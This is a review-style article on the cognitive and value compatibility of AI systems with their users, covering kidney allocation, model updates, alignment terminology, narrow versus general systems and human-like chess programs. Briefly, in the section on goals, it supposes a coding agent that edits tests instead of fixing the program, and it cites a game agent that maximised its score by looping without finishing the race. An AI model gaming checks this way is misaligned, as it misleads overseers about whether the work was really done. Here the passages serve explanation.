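# Cognitive and value compatibility between AI systems and their human users

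## What it means for an AI system to be compatible with its user

An AI system is compatible with its user to the extent that the person can work with what the system does and accept how it weighs outcomes. The subject draws on cognitive science, machine learning, moral philosophy and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Compatibility differs from accuracy because a system can give good answers and still use concepts its user doesn't share or make trade-offs she would refuse.

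*Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues for AI that reasons as its users do, and it illustrates both sides of compatibility with a case. A physician must decide which dying patient receives an available kidney, and her hospital requires her to let an AI system decide on her behalf. System A decides as she would when calm and rested. System B reaches similar decisions through a mechanism that she understands but finds foreign.

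An interview study suggests what the two mechanisms might look like. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked twenty members of the US public how they would allocate kidneys. The hypothetical patients differed in six features: years of life the transplant would add, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Half of the participants used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. After hearing that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, several counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Many computer models of such choices instead give each feature a weight and add up the results.

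Suppose the physician puts anyone who has waited at least five years ahead of anyone who has not, and otherwise favours the patient with more dependents. System A applies her rule. System B gives one point for each year of waiting and 1.5 for each dependent, and picks the patient with the higher total. (The rule and the points are invented.) The two systems order most pairs of patients the same way. For example, both choose a patient with no dependents who has waited seven years over one with three dependents who has waited one year, System B by 7 points to 5.5. They disagree when one patient has no dependents and has waited four years, and the other has one dependent and has waited one year. Neither has waited five years, so the physician and System A choose the patient with the dependent, while System B chooses the other by 4 points to 2.5.

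She could have worked out that answer by hand, but she would not have expected it, and she can't easily correct it. No choice of weights gets both pairs right, because the second pair requires a dependent to count for more than three years of waiting, while the first stays right only if a dependent counts for less than two.

### The two definitions

Cognitive compatibility is the degree to which a given user, on a given task, can predict, understand, correct and continue what a system does. System A does well on all four. If the hospital network fails halfway down the list, the physician can finish the job as the system would have. She can understand what System B does, but she has little ability to predict, correct or continue it.

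Value compatibility is the degree to which a system settles trade-offs in ways that a given person or group would accept on reflection. By this measure, it is less certain which of the two systems is more compatible with the physician. She might look at the second pair, think about the three extra years of waiting, and decide that her five-year threshold was too crude. System B would then have been closer to her values than the system that copied her.

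Both definitions involve four things: a system, a person or group, a task, and the respect in which the system and the person or group may or may not fit (concepts, mistakes, reasoning or values). The same system can therefore be compatible with one person and not another. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about who should receive a kidney gave weight to dependents because the transplant would then help more people, while others thought this unfair to the childless. All twenty judged the same two hard comparisons, and 14 chose patient A in the first and 12 in the second. A system that gives everyone the same answer would therefore disagree with at least six of them on the first comparison and eight on the second.

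Compatibility depends just as much on the task. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, recall that the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with a move he said no human would have made. That was welcome in a board game, but mistakes no human driver would make are a problem in a self-driving car, because the drivers around it cannot anticipate them.

People also tolerate only some differences. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who must weigh their own safety against their patients'. Medics were willing to hand triage decisions to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, as long as it fell within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group.

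The words "on reflection" matter in the second definition because people's choices can differ from their values. A hiring manager may sincerely value educational diversity but heavily favour candidates from elite universities, and a system that learns from her choices will learn to favour them too. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives three reasons for distrusting choices as a guide: people choose things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and people with few opportunities learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks, which need not benefit the person who clicks or reflect her values. Even on reflection, people may have no settled view of some trade-offs for a system to fit. Four of the twenty people in the kidney interviews changed their opinions during the conversation,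 and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

### How a system comes by its way of deciding

Most current AI systems are models, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values. Training adjusts those values, usually over many examples, to increase or reduce some measure of the outputs, called the objective. For System B, the objective might be the share of past cases in which the model picks the same patient as the physician did.

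In supervised learning, people supply labelled examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. Designers can seldom measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Gabriel gives the example of an agent that learned to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, by going round in circles and never finishing the race.

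An objective that rewards only outputs doesn't determine the process that produces them. A formal version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone can't identify the right one. Similarly, two AI systems can match every decision in a physician's records and still make different decisions about the next patient.

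A representation is the internal numerical code that a system gives to an input, and the closer two codes are, the more alike the system treats their inputs. A simple code might have just two numbers, one for the shape of the animal in a photograph and one for the amount of snow. A wolf in snow gets (1, 1), a wolf on grass (1, 0) and a husky in snow (0.8, 1). The first wolf is at a distance of 1 from the second wolf but only 0.2 from the husky, so the system groups pictures by snow more than by species. Real codes have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody has labelled what each one represents.

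A language model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is trained largely to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers commonly fine-tune language models using people's ratings of the models' answers, which is one way human preferences get into the system.

### Accuracy, similarity and other near neighbours

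An update can make an AI system more accurate but less compatible with its user. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which discharged patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. As a rough measure of compatibility, the paper proposes a score equal to the fraction of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. With 100 patients, if the new version corrects all five old errors and makes two new ones, the score is 93/95, or about 0.98. The score is high even though both new errors fall on patients she has stopped checking. The paper therefore adds a stricter test, which an update passes only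 if it introduces no new errors in the cases where the particular user relies on the system.

Bansal and colleagues also tested this with paid online workers. In a game of 150 rounds, workers judged whether objects were defective with help from an assistant that was right 80% of the time. They earned four cents for accepting correct advice, lost sixteen for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Always accepting the advice therefore earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16), and workers could make money only by learning where the assistant failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85% for some workers. Those whose assistant now failed in new places did worse than workers who got no update, while those whose assistant had only stopped making some of its old errors did better. The true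 labels were random so that workers couldn't become experts in the objects themselves. A doctor's own knowledge might reduce the harm from an update that introduces new errors, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

People most easily confuse compatibility with similarity. A match, which is a measured similarity between a system and people in one respect, is only one of several routes to compatibility. A pocket calculator works in binary arithmetic, which is nothing like the method children learn at school. It is still compatible with its user, because she knows what it will do with any two numbers, notices when she has hit a wrong key, and can carry on from the result. A confidence trickster is similar to his victim but incompatible with her. He shares her concepts and follows her reasoning closely, which is how he knows what she will overlook, but she can't predict him and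 would never accept how he trades off her savings against his own.

A match between a system and its user can also help in one part of a task and do nothing in another. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who follows her own judgment when she feels confident. When she is unsure, she takes the system's advice with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases on which it agreed with her. In an invented example, she is right on 60% of the cases she is unsure about.

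- A system that copies her everywhere wins her full reliance and leaves her at 60%.
- A system that is right on 90% of the unsure cases, but contradicts her on 40% of the confident ones, gets its advice accepted only 60% of the time. She ends at 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78%.
- A system that is right on only 80% of the unsure cases, and never contradicts her on the confident ones, brings her to 80%.

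Amin and colleagues assume the reliance rule, based on earlier experiments about trust, and the third system's agreement is harmless only if the user's confidence is well placed. Still, the rule gives a reason to ask where a system and its user match before asking how much they match.

Ease of use is closer to the term's original meaning. Taylor (1996), in *Cognitive approach to human-centered systems design*, described a method for measuring "cognitive compatibility" and recommended intuitive interfaces and displays that match users' mental models. But a system can be easy to use and still fit its user poorly. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to associate the word "wolf" with snow in the background. An app that used this classifier to name an animal in plain English at one tap would be easy to use, but few users would foresee that it could label a husky in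 snow a wolf.

Obeying an order is not always compatible with the user's values, because people sometimes give poor orders. In one scenario in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift the crate and risk dropping it, or decline and offer to fetch a dolly. Declining disobeys the order, but most supervisors would presumably prefer it if they thought for a moment. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) mathematically compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. If the second robot has a correct model of the person, it never does worse on average, and it does better if she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences. But a robot whose model leaves out something she cares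 about can do worse than one that simply obeys, and the paper concludes that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

A system can be compatible with a person's values and still make morally wrong choices. The hiring manager would presumably disown her unintended lean towards elite universities if someone showed it to her, so a system that reproduces it matches her choices but not her values. But a landlord who turns away tenants of one ethnic group might defend the practice however long he thought about it. A screening system that does the same is compatible with his values, and it is wrong. Gabriel finds the same problem in proposals to follow what people would want if they were rational and well informed, since people can reason well from good information and still have cruel ends. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that most research has considered a single human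 operator. Including the rejected tenants would at least reveal the conflict, though a whole society can share a prejudice too.

### Names in the literature

Researchers mostly write of "alignment", with an adjective in front, and they use the word for both match and compatibility.

Representational alignment is the most exact of these terms. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. The paper lists other names for it, including latent space alignment, conceptual alignment and representational similarity. Representational alignment is a match in concepts, and it can be high or low regardless of what the user can do with the system.

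Rane and colleagues use "concept alignment" to mean that a system understands the world through the same concepts as people. This is also a match in concepts, but their goal is for people to converse with machines as well as they do with each other, which is closer to cognitive compatibility. Shared words are not enough for such conversation. For example, a young child who thinks a taller glass must hold more will have trouble agreeing with an adult on how to divide juice fairly, even though both know the word "more". In the earlier paper *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues make the stronger claim that shared concepts must come before shared values.

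Keswani and colleagues define cognitive alignment by two requirements, and they report survey evidence that many people want it. The system must reason as its user does, or would with enough time and information, and it must explain its outputs faithfully, by reporting the process that actually produced them. A faithful explanation supports cognitive compatibility whether or not the system's reasoning matches the user's. Keswani and colleagues leave open how deep the match must go, since "how I think" could refer to anything from neurons to principles, but they suggest starting with the factors a person consciously weighs. *Rationalize* (2026) describes alignment as a two-way process in which users adjust a system's goals and assumptions and also learn how its concepts differ from their own. This learning changes the user rather than the system, and it can raise cognitive compatibility without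 making their reasoning more alike.

Value alignment is the loosest of the four terms. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Gabriel distinguishes six meanings by what the system follows: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her objective interests, or values, meaning what a person or society holds to be morally right. Following instructions is obedience, while following revealed preferences produces a match in choices. Following informed preferences comes closest to value compatibility with one person. For a group, the closest is Gabriel's own proposal, which is to follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could all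 endorse on reflection. So when a study reports "value alignment" based on agreement with people's recorded choices, it has measured a match, and researchers still need to ask those people whether they stand by their choices.

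## How purpose-built systems differ from general models

A narrow AI system can also be human-like, although people often treat the two as opposites. Each of the two kidney systems does one job, yet System A reasons as the physician does and System B doesn't. Developers design and train a purpose-built system for one task or a narrow family of tasks. They train a general model, such as a language model, on broad human data, and people can use it for many tasks. The usual contrast between them conflates how many tasks a system handles, where its goal comes from, and how closely its processing resembles a person's.

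### Scope, goal and resemblance

In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) calls an AI system narrow if it works only on a specific set of tasks, can't carry what it has learned into very different contexts, and can't reinterpret its task in light of the wider world. If the task changes even slightly, someone usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system. Language models fit this definition awkwardly. Goertzel called those of mid-2023 "closed-scope" systems. They could handle a wider range of tasks than any one person, but only tasks that had examples on the internet when their developers trained them. He warned that particular abilities would probably have improved by the time anyone read the paper, and the label may not fit later models.

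Scope tells us little about the goal or the processing, as five examples show.

| System | Tasks | Where its goal comes from | Resemblance to a person's processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding model | Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence | Laboratory measurements of known proteins | Little to compare, since nobody can do this by eye |
| Route planner | Finding the quickest route | A rule that its designers wrote | Low: it adds up travel times across thousands of junctions |
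| Program trained to imitate human players | Choosing moves in one game | Records of human games | High in the moves, uncertain in the process |
| Language model | Many | Human text and ratings, then each user's request | High in the wording, disputed in the process |
| Language model fine-tuned to sort insurance claims | One | The insurer's examples | Much the same as the original model's |

The route planner and the game program each do one task, but the planner is built to find the best route, while the game program is built to choose the move a person would make, even if it is a mistake. Fine-tuning narrows a language model to one task but leaves most of its inner workings unchanged.

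Some researchers try to design AI systems that resemble people. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* distinguishes "cognitive AI", which uses findings from cognitive science to model how people perceive, learn and decide, from "machine AI", which gets its performance by optimising on large amounts of data. A cognitive model may be more human-like than a machine-AI system even if it covers only a single laboratory task. The article proposes combining the two, for example by training a machine-AI system on human-like data generated by a cognitive model.

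### In what sense a system has a goal

The word "goal" can mean an objective that designers write down, one that an observer ascribes to a system to explain its behaviour, or one that the system acquires in training.

A written objective is often a piece of software. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes the reward function in reinforcement learning as a program that runs after each step and returns a single number, which might be the profit a company made during that step. The paper also sketches a system for choosing adverts in which the objective is only one component. The system lists the available adverts, hand-written rules remove the illegal ones, and another component estimates the profit from each of the rest. Suppose a gambling advert would earn nine cents and a shoe advert four. The system would show an adult the gambling advert, but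 the rules would remove it for a child, who would see the shoe advert instead. The objective is profit in both cases, so someone who knew only the objective would predict the child's advert wrongly.

The fact that a system behaves as if it were maximising something is weak evidence that it has a goal in any richer sense. Economists and AI theorists often rely on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some function that assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that these conditions are easy to meet. A system meets them if it does nothing, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once, since a single action can't be inconsistent.

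Ascribing a goal to a system can still be a good way to predict its behaviour. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses the example of desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. Assuming that an ant wants to get home predicts its path well. But if an ant relied only on this tracking and someone carried it ten metres to the left, it would walk to a spot ten metres to the left of the nest.

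A goal learned in training is harder to establish. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain why in *Misalignment or misuse?*. In the common form of reinforcement learning they discuss, the reward adjusts the system's internal values, and the system comes to associate situations with actions that earned reward there. The result may be a set of competing habits, each triggered by a particular context, in a system that doesn't pursue reward at all. But they argue that the same training can also produce a system that plans, and they expect very capable systems to do so because planning handles new situations better than fixed habits do. One sign of planning would be that the system looks for another way to the same end when its usual means stop working, rather than repeating its habits or stalling.

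A thermostat has a goal in some of these senses but not others. It has a written objective, say 20 degrees, but no learned goal, since nobody trained it. The description "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behavior until someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, which keeps the heating off even when the room is cold. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) want users to learn that some AI systems are about as excited about reaching their goals as a refrigerator is about keeping a milkshake cold.

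A system that ranks posts in a social media feed may have clicks as its written objective. If the developers trained it only to estimate the chance of a click on each post, and it sorts posts by that estimate, it need not represent anything about the user's evening. A tired user could still predict her feed quite well by assuming that the system wants to keep her awake. A learned goal is more plausible if the developers trained the system by reinforcement learning on the hours she spends on the feed over several months, because it can then get reward for showing posts that increase her use only later.

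A software agent, now usually built around a language model, takes an instruction, runs programs, reads the results and continues until the job is finished. Suppose a user asks one to repair a program so that it passes its tests. Ascribing that goal to the agent predicts its behavior well, because it will usually try a second repair when the first fails. However, training that rewarded passed tests could have taught the agent either to repair programs or to get tests to pass. Both fit the training record, but if the agent can edit the tests, the second could lead it to change them instead of repairing the program.

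A purpose-built system has the goal its designers built it for, and observers can nearly always ascribe a goal to it, but the system itself may not have learned one. Users mostly work with the ascribed goal, which doesn't have to be literally true of the machine. They do need to know when they can no longer use it to predict what the system will do. This is easier to find out for a thermostat than for an agent.

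### What each kind of system notices and how it fails

A purpose-built system can respond only to the inputs its designers give it. If an insurer's claim scorer receives twelve numbers about each claim, the claimant's spelling cannot affect the score. A language model fine-tuned for the same narrow task can still respond to anything in the claimant's letter, so it can use a detail that nobody thought to turn into a number, but it can also mark down a claimant for writing like someone with little schooling.

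Both kinds of system learn and remember differently from people. People learn by acting, but Drexler stresses that AI developers usually separate learning from acting. They pool experience from many copies, train centrally and then send out a finished system that may learn nothing from its own use. With self-driving cars, this could mean learning from millions of miles of driving a day. Developers can also copy a skill from one machine to another, which no human teacher can do. A user who rejects a route planner's suggestion on Monday may well get the same one on Tuesday, and an update based on other people's journeys can then change the planner's behaviour when she has done nothing. A language model can take a correction into account for the rest of a conversation, because the correction is part of the text it is continuing, but the correction will not carry over to the next conversation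 unless the product stores it.

Purpose-built systems and language models also differ in how they generalise. A protein-folding model extends patterns it found in known proteins, while a simple route planner doesn't generalise at all because it calculates each answer from the map. A language model generalises from what people have written. It can therefore interpret a request its designers didn't foresee by treating it like similar requests, which helps when the requests really are similar.

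Narrow systems and general models fail differently outside the tasks they handle well. Korteling and colleagues regard narrow systems as poorly suited to tasks with little structure and to rare events such as emergencies, where fixed procedures seldom work and people have to step in. A route planner with no data on floods will direct drivers onto flooded roads, but some of its limits are obvious because users can only ask it about routes. A language model gives its user less warning because it usually produces a fluent answer whether or not it handles the task well. The narrow system loses this advantage inside its domain, where a user who trusts its stated purpose has no more warning of an odd mistake than she would from a general model. The classifier that took snow for a sign of wolves made its errors on the task its developers had trained it for.

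### The case for AI that is unlike people

Korteling and colleagues think that AI will keep qualities unlike human ones, and that designers should use those differences. They argue that nervous systems evolved over more than a billion years for tasks like moving, finding food and recognising patterns, while deliberate reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old and relies on the same machinery. Lateral inhibition, one feature of that machinery, exaggerates differences between neighbouring signals. This helps people see the edges of objects, but it can distort judgments that require weighing evidence exactly. Psychologists have described over 200 such biases, and training does little to remove them.

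Digital machines and people have different strengths and limits. Human nerves carry signals at no more than 120 metres per second, far slower than electronic circuits, but the brain uses far less energy than a computer of comparable power. Korteling and colleagues also cite Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. They conclude that even a machine with general intelligence would have a different mix of abilities from a person, unless its makers deliberately degraded it. A machine that shares its user's biases will tend to miss the same things, so they recommend connecting several narrow systems that are good at what people do badly.

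The paper also argues that trust should rest on tested performance. People trust aeroplanes and mobile phones without understanding them, and they often invent explanations for their own decisions afterwards. The paper suggests that an honest black box may be more trustworthy than a person who confabulates. Developers should verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it achieves its intended purpose.

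This is a good argument against requiring every system to think like a person, but it gives weaker support for judging a system by performance alone. A validated success rate is an average over test cases, so it can hide errors in the cases a user no longer checks, as with the doctor's updated readmission system. Korteling and colleagues partly concede this by calling for training in "Intelligence Awareness", which would teach users, among other things, when they can safely leave a decision to AI. Their proposal therefore relies on users to learn where the errors fall and adapt to the machine.

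The argument from hardware supports lasting differences in speed, copying and energy use, but general language models get their concepts and habits from human text. To predict that text well, a model has to capture how people group things, what they leave unsaid and how they go wrong. If most writers overrate the danger of flying in the weeks after a crash, a model that predicts their sentences accurately must be able to reproduce the mistake. It may then share some of the biases that Korteling and colleagues hoped machines would avoid, and some of the concepts that would make it easier to work with. They also expected AI to have difficulty interpreting human language in the near future, which language models have since disproved, although they did mention that GPT-3, an early language model, could learn language tasks from a few examples.

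Training on human text makes a general model more likely than a route planner to resemble people, but it doesn't show in which respects. Text records people's conclusions much more often than how they reached them, and a model can get a sum right without doing anything like carrying the one.

### Many bounded services or one general agent

Developers can confine a general model to a bounded job, even if it absorbs a great deal from people. Drexler made the fullest case for doing so in 2019, under the name "comprehensive AI services". *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the LessWrong discussion forum, defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler contrasts this with a single general agent that pursues open-ended goals.

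Drexler's main example of a narrow task that needs broad knowledge is translation. A translator improves with knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and many other subjects, and it may eventually need more knowledge than any person has. Its task is still only to turn one text into another, and the episode ends when it has done so. If developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something other than the translation is waste. In Drexler's account, general ability comes from the whole collection of services, including the service of developing new ones.

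Dividing work among purpose-built services has advantages for users. Developers can test a stable product extensively before releasing it, and a user can put the same question to two competing services or have one criticise the other's proposal, a check she loses if a single agent does everything. But a user with forty services has to learn the limits of each, while a general assistant would give her only one system to get used to.

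Drexler expects people to resist his picture because of assumptions that fit animals. An animal is a continuing individual that learns from its own experience and has to look after itself. A machine need not have any of these traits, and it can acquire human-like skills without a human-like structure of goals. He returned to this theme in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which traces deep intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every intelligence known before AI came from biological evolution. His argument shows only that human-likeness need not bring human ambitions, and it does not settle whether human-likeness brings human values.

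Events have partly borne Drexler out. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with intuiting, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. But many of those services now run on a few general models, so one product's quirks may turn up in another that looks unrelated. Developers also have strong incentives to build agents, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note. Customers who want a result without dividing the work into tasks will pay for a system that divides it for them. Drexler himself acknowledges that services could unintentionally combine into something that behaves like a troublesome agent, and he singles out systems that learn to act flexibly among people as a special risk. A system with a bounded job can still have a harmful objective, and he mentions the chatbot XiaoIce,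 which was trained both to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going as long as possible.

### One capacity or many

The choice between services and agents reflects a disagreement about what intelligence is. Oldenburg and colleagues call the two sides realists and pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that it is many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings, with no common scale for comparing them.

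A formula from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expresses the realist view. It scores a system by how well it achieves goals in each of many environments, multiplies each result by a weight for that environment, and adds them up:

intelligence = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

Here V is the system's success in an environment and w is the weight. Suppose there are only two environments, route planning and conversation, with invented scores. A route planner gets 1.0 and 0, and a language model gets 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the planner scores 0.5 and the language model 0.75. If route planning has a weight of 0.9 and conversation 0.1, the planner scores 0.9 and the language model 0.63. A realist needs a principled reason for using one set of weights, while a pluralist takes the reversal as a sign that the weights determined the ranking.

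The ants' way of navigating suits a featureless desert but would fail in a forest full of obstacles, so pluralists deny that there is one best way to navigate. Realists answer that ants and people approximate solutions to the same abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, using different abilities. Pluralists reply that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's interpretation, which attributes a human goal to the ant. Realists can point to physics, where universal laws underlie very varied phenomena, but pluralists say this comparison assumes that intelligence has universal building blocks. Pluralism also has a problem, because if every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

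More data may not end the dispute, because each side can explain the same results in its own terms. When GPT-4 did well across many subjects, researchers at Microsoft saw an early form of general intelligence. Pluralists saw a very large stock of statistical patterns and success on tests designed around human abilities. Oldenburg and colleagues describe how the disagreement extends to safety, where realists look for methods that will work in every context and pluralists want separate checks for each one.

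For compatibility, the pluralists seem right to evaluate intelligence domain by domain, even if their theory of it is wrong. Oldenburg and colleagues describe an intermediate position that combines this practice with the view that intelligence is one thing. If there is a single underlying capacity, the physician might be able to use it to estimate how good a new system is likely to be at medicine, but she would still have to find out whether she could predict its decisions about kidneys.

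## How the training goal shapes a game program's fit with human partners

In chess, designers can change a program's goal while keeping its task the same. They have trained closely related programs to win, to predict the move a person would make, and to win with a weaker partner on the same side. Chess ratings, which are based on wins and losses, also measure players' skill well. Researchers can therefore compare how programs with different goals fit players of known skill.

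### Programs trained to win

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores the likely continuations. Leela is an open-source program with the same design. In 2020, Stockfish, the perennial computer champion, relied on a much faster search and on scoring rules that human experts had written. Commentators thought AlphaZero played in a more human style than programs like Stockfish, although it had never seen a human game.

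In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how closely these kinds of program resemble people. They used move-matching accuracy, which is the share of positions from human games in which a program picks the move the player made. They tested the programs on 10,000 games from the website Lichess at each of nine rating levels from 1100 to 1900, where the site's average rating is about 1525. They left out the openings, which many players memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of the moves and Leela at most 46%. This gives the commentators some support, but Leela still chose a different move from the player more than half the time.

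No program can reach 100% on this measure. If 60% of players with a given rating would move the knight in some position and 40% the bishop, the best single prediction is right 60% of the time.

Chess websites usually make a strong engine beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, but this did not make Stockfish play more like weak players when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of it. The versions that searched deepest were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including players they would easily beat. Every version also predicted strong players better than weak ones. Versions of Leela saved before its training had finished were no better at matching a particular skill level. One of them matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

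Weakening a chess engine makes it lose more often, but not in the way people lose. An engine that looks three moves ahead detects every threat within that distance and none beyond it. A beginner may plan an attack five moves long and overlook a bishop on the far side of the board. One player in a later study by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, complained of the "absurd mistakes" that Stockfish makes at its lowest setting. Because two players with the same rating can share few mistakes, researchers also use a separate measure, error consistency, to compare the mistakes themselves.

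### Programs trained to predict people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses AlphaZero's network design but learns to predict the next move a human player made. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million human games at one skill level. They note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. They removed the search because looking ahead made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

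Each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players close to the level it had learned from, with a peak accuracy of about 51% to 53%. Even when the version for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, the worst pairing, it matched 46% of them, as many as Leela at its best. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, so its advantage didn't come only from obvious good moves.

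Later programs improved on these numbers. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a program called Allie to imitate people's moves, thinking times and resignations. On their test set, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves, against 51.6% for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, a language model not designed for chess, matched 53.7%. It had the advantage of receiving the whole game so far as input, but the result fits the idea that general models learn human habits from human data.

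Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, give perhaps the clearest evidence that the training goal matters more than the network design. They trained one design on human games to get Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves on the same test set. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves. They also trained the design on games that Leela had played against itself, which added over 100 rating points to Leela's strength. Monroe and colleagues conclude that performance and human compatibility need not be opposing goals. Their conclusion holds for the design, but they still had to train a separate program for each goal, and neither program achieves both.

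Predicting people well also helps a program match their playing strength. Zhang and colleagues had Maia and four versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The best-matched version of Allie searched more deeply in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. Its playing strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average, compared with 146 for Maia. Players praised its humanlike mistakes, though they all knew they were playing a program.

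A program can make human-like moves without having human-like knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from the model's representation whether a chess concept applies, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96% of the time across 172 concepts, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. They then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns the representation into a move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% in positions not used in the retraining.

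So Maia-2, when set to a beginner's rating, usually encodes the threat but still plays the beginner's move. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the retraining supplied the best moves as examples, so we can't conclude that the model would have found them unaided. People also fail to use things they know. But a chess teacher who used Maia-2 as a stand-in for a pupil might learn which mistake to expect but not which idea the pupil lacks.

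Players with the same rating also differ, so researchers have tried fitting models to individuals. *Matilda* reports that training Maia further on one person's games raises accuracy by four to five points, but only with at least 5,000 games. A newer method can predict an individual's moves from about 20 games. However, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) fitted Maia-2 to single players and improved its average accuracy by only 0.5%. The paper takes this as a sign that move accuracy is a poor measure of personal style.

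Move-matching also measures only how well the program predicts the player, while cognitive compatibility depends on how well the player can predict, correct and continue the program's play. A player would probably find Maia's moves easier to anticipate than Leela's, but she could not rely on them to rescue a bad position, because a version of Maia at her level will often make the same mistake she would.

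### Programs trained to win beside a weaker partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tried to build strong programs whose moves a weaker partner can follow up well. They tested the programs in two team versions of chess. In both, the program shares a side with a weak partner, the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100, who are roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. The opposing team is Leela and another copy of the same Maia.

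In the tag team, a coin flip before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and they can't consult. This resembles a self-driving car that may have to hand control to its driver at any moment. In "hand and brain", which people also play for fun, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one decides which knight to move and where. This is more like a system that narrows down the options and leaves the choice to a person.

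The researchers built three kinds of strong partner.

- The tree agent adds a search to Maia. It looks ahead through the moves that a Maia-like player would be likely to make, so it allows for the partner's habits without using a superhuman engine.
- The expector agent uses models of the other players. In the tag team it takes a few candidate moves, simulates the four possible results of the next two coin flips, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain it names the piece with the best average over the moves its partner is likely to make with it.
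- The attuned agent starts as Leela. The researchers trained it further on a set of 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia, so that its estimates of who is winning take Maia's mistakes into account.

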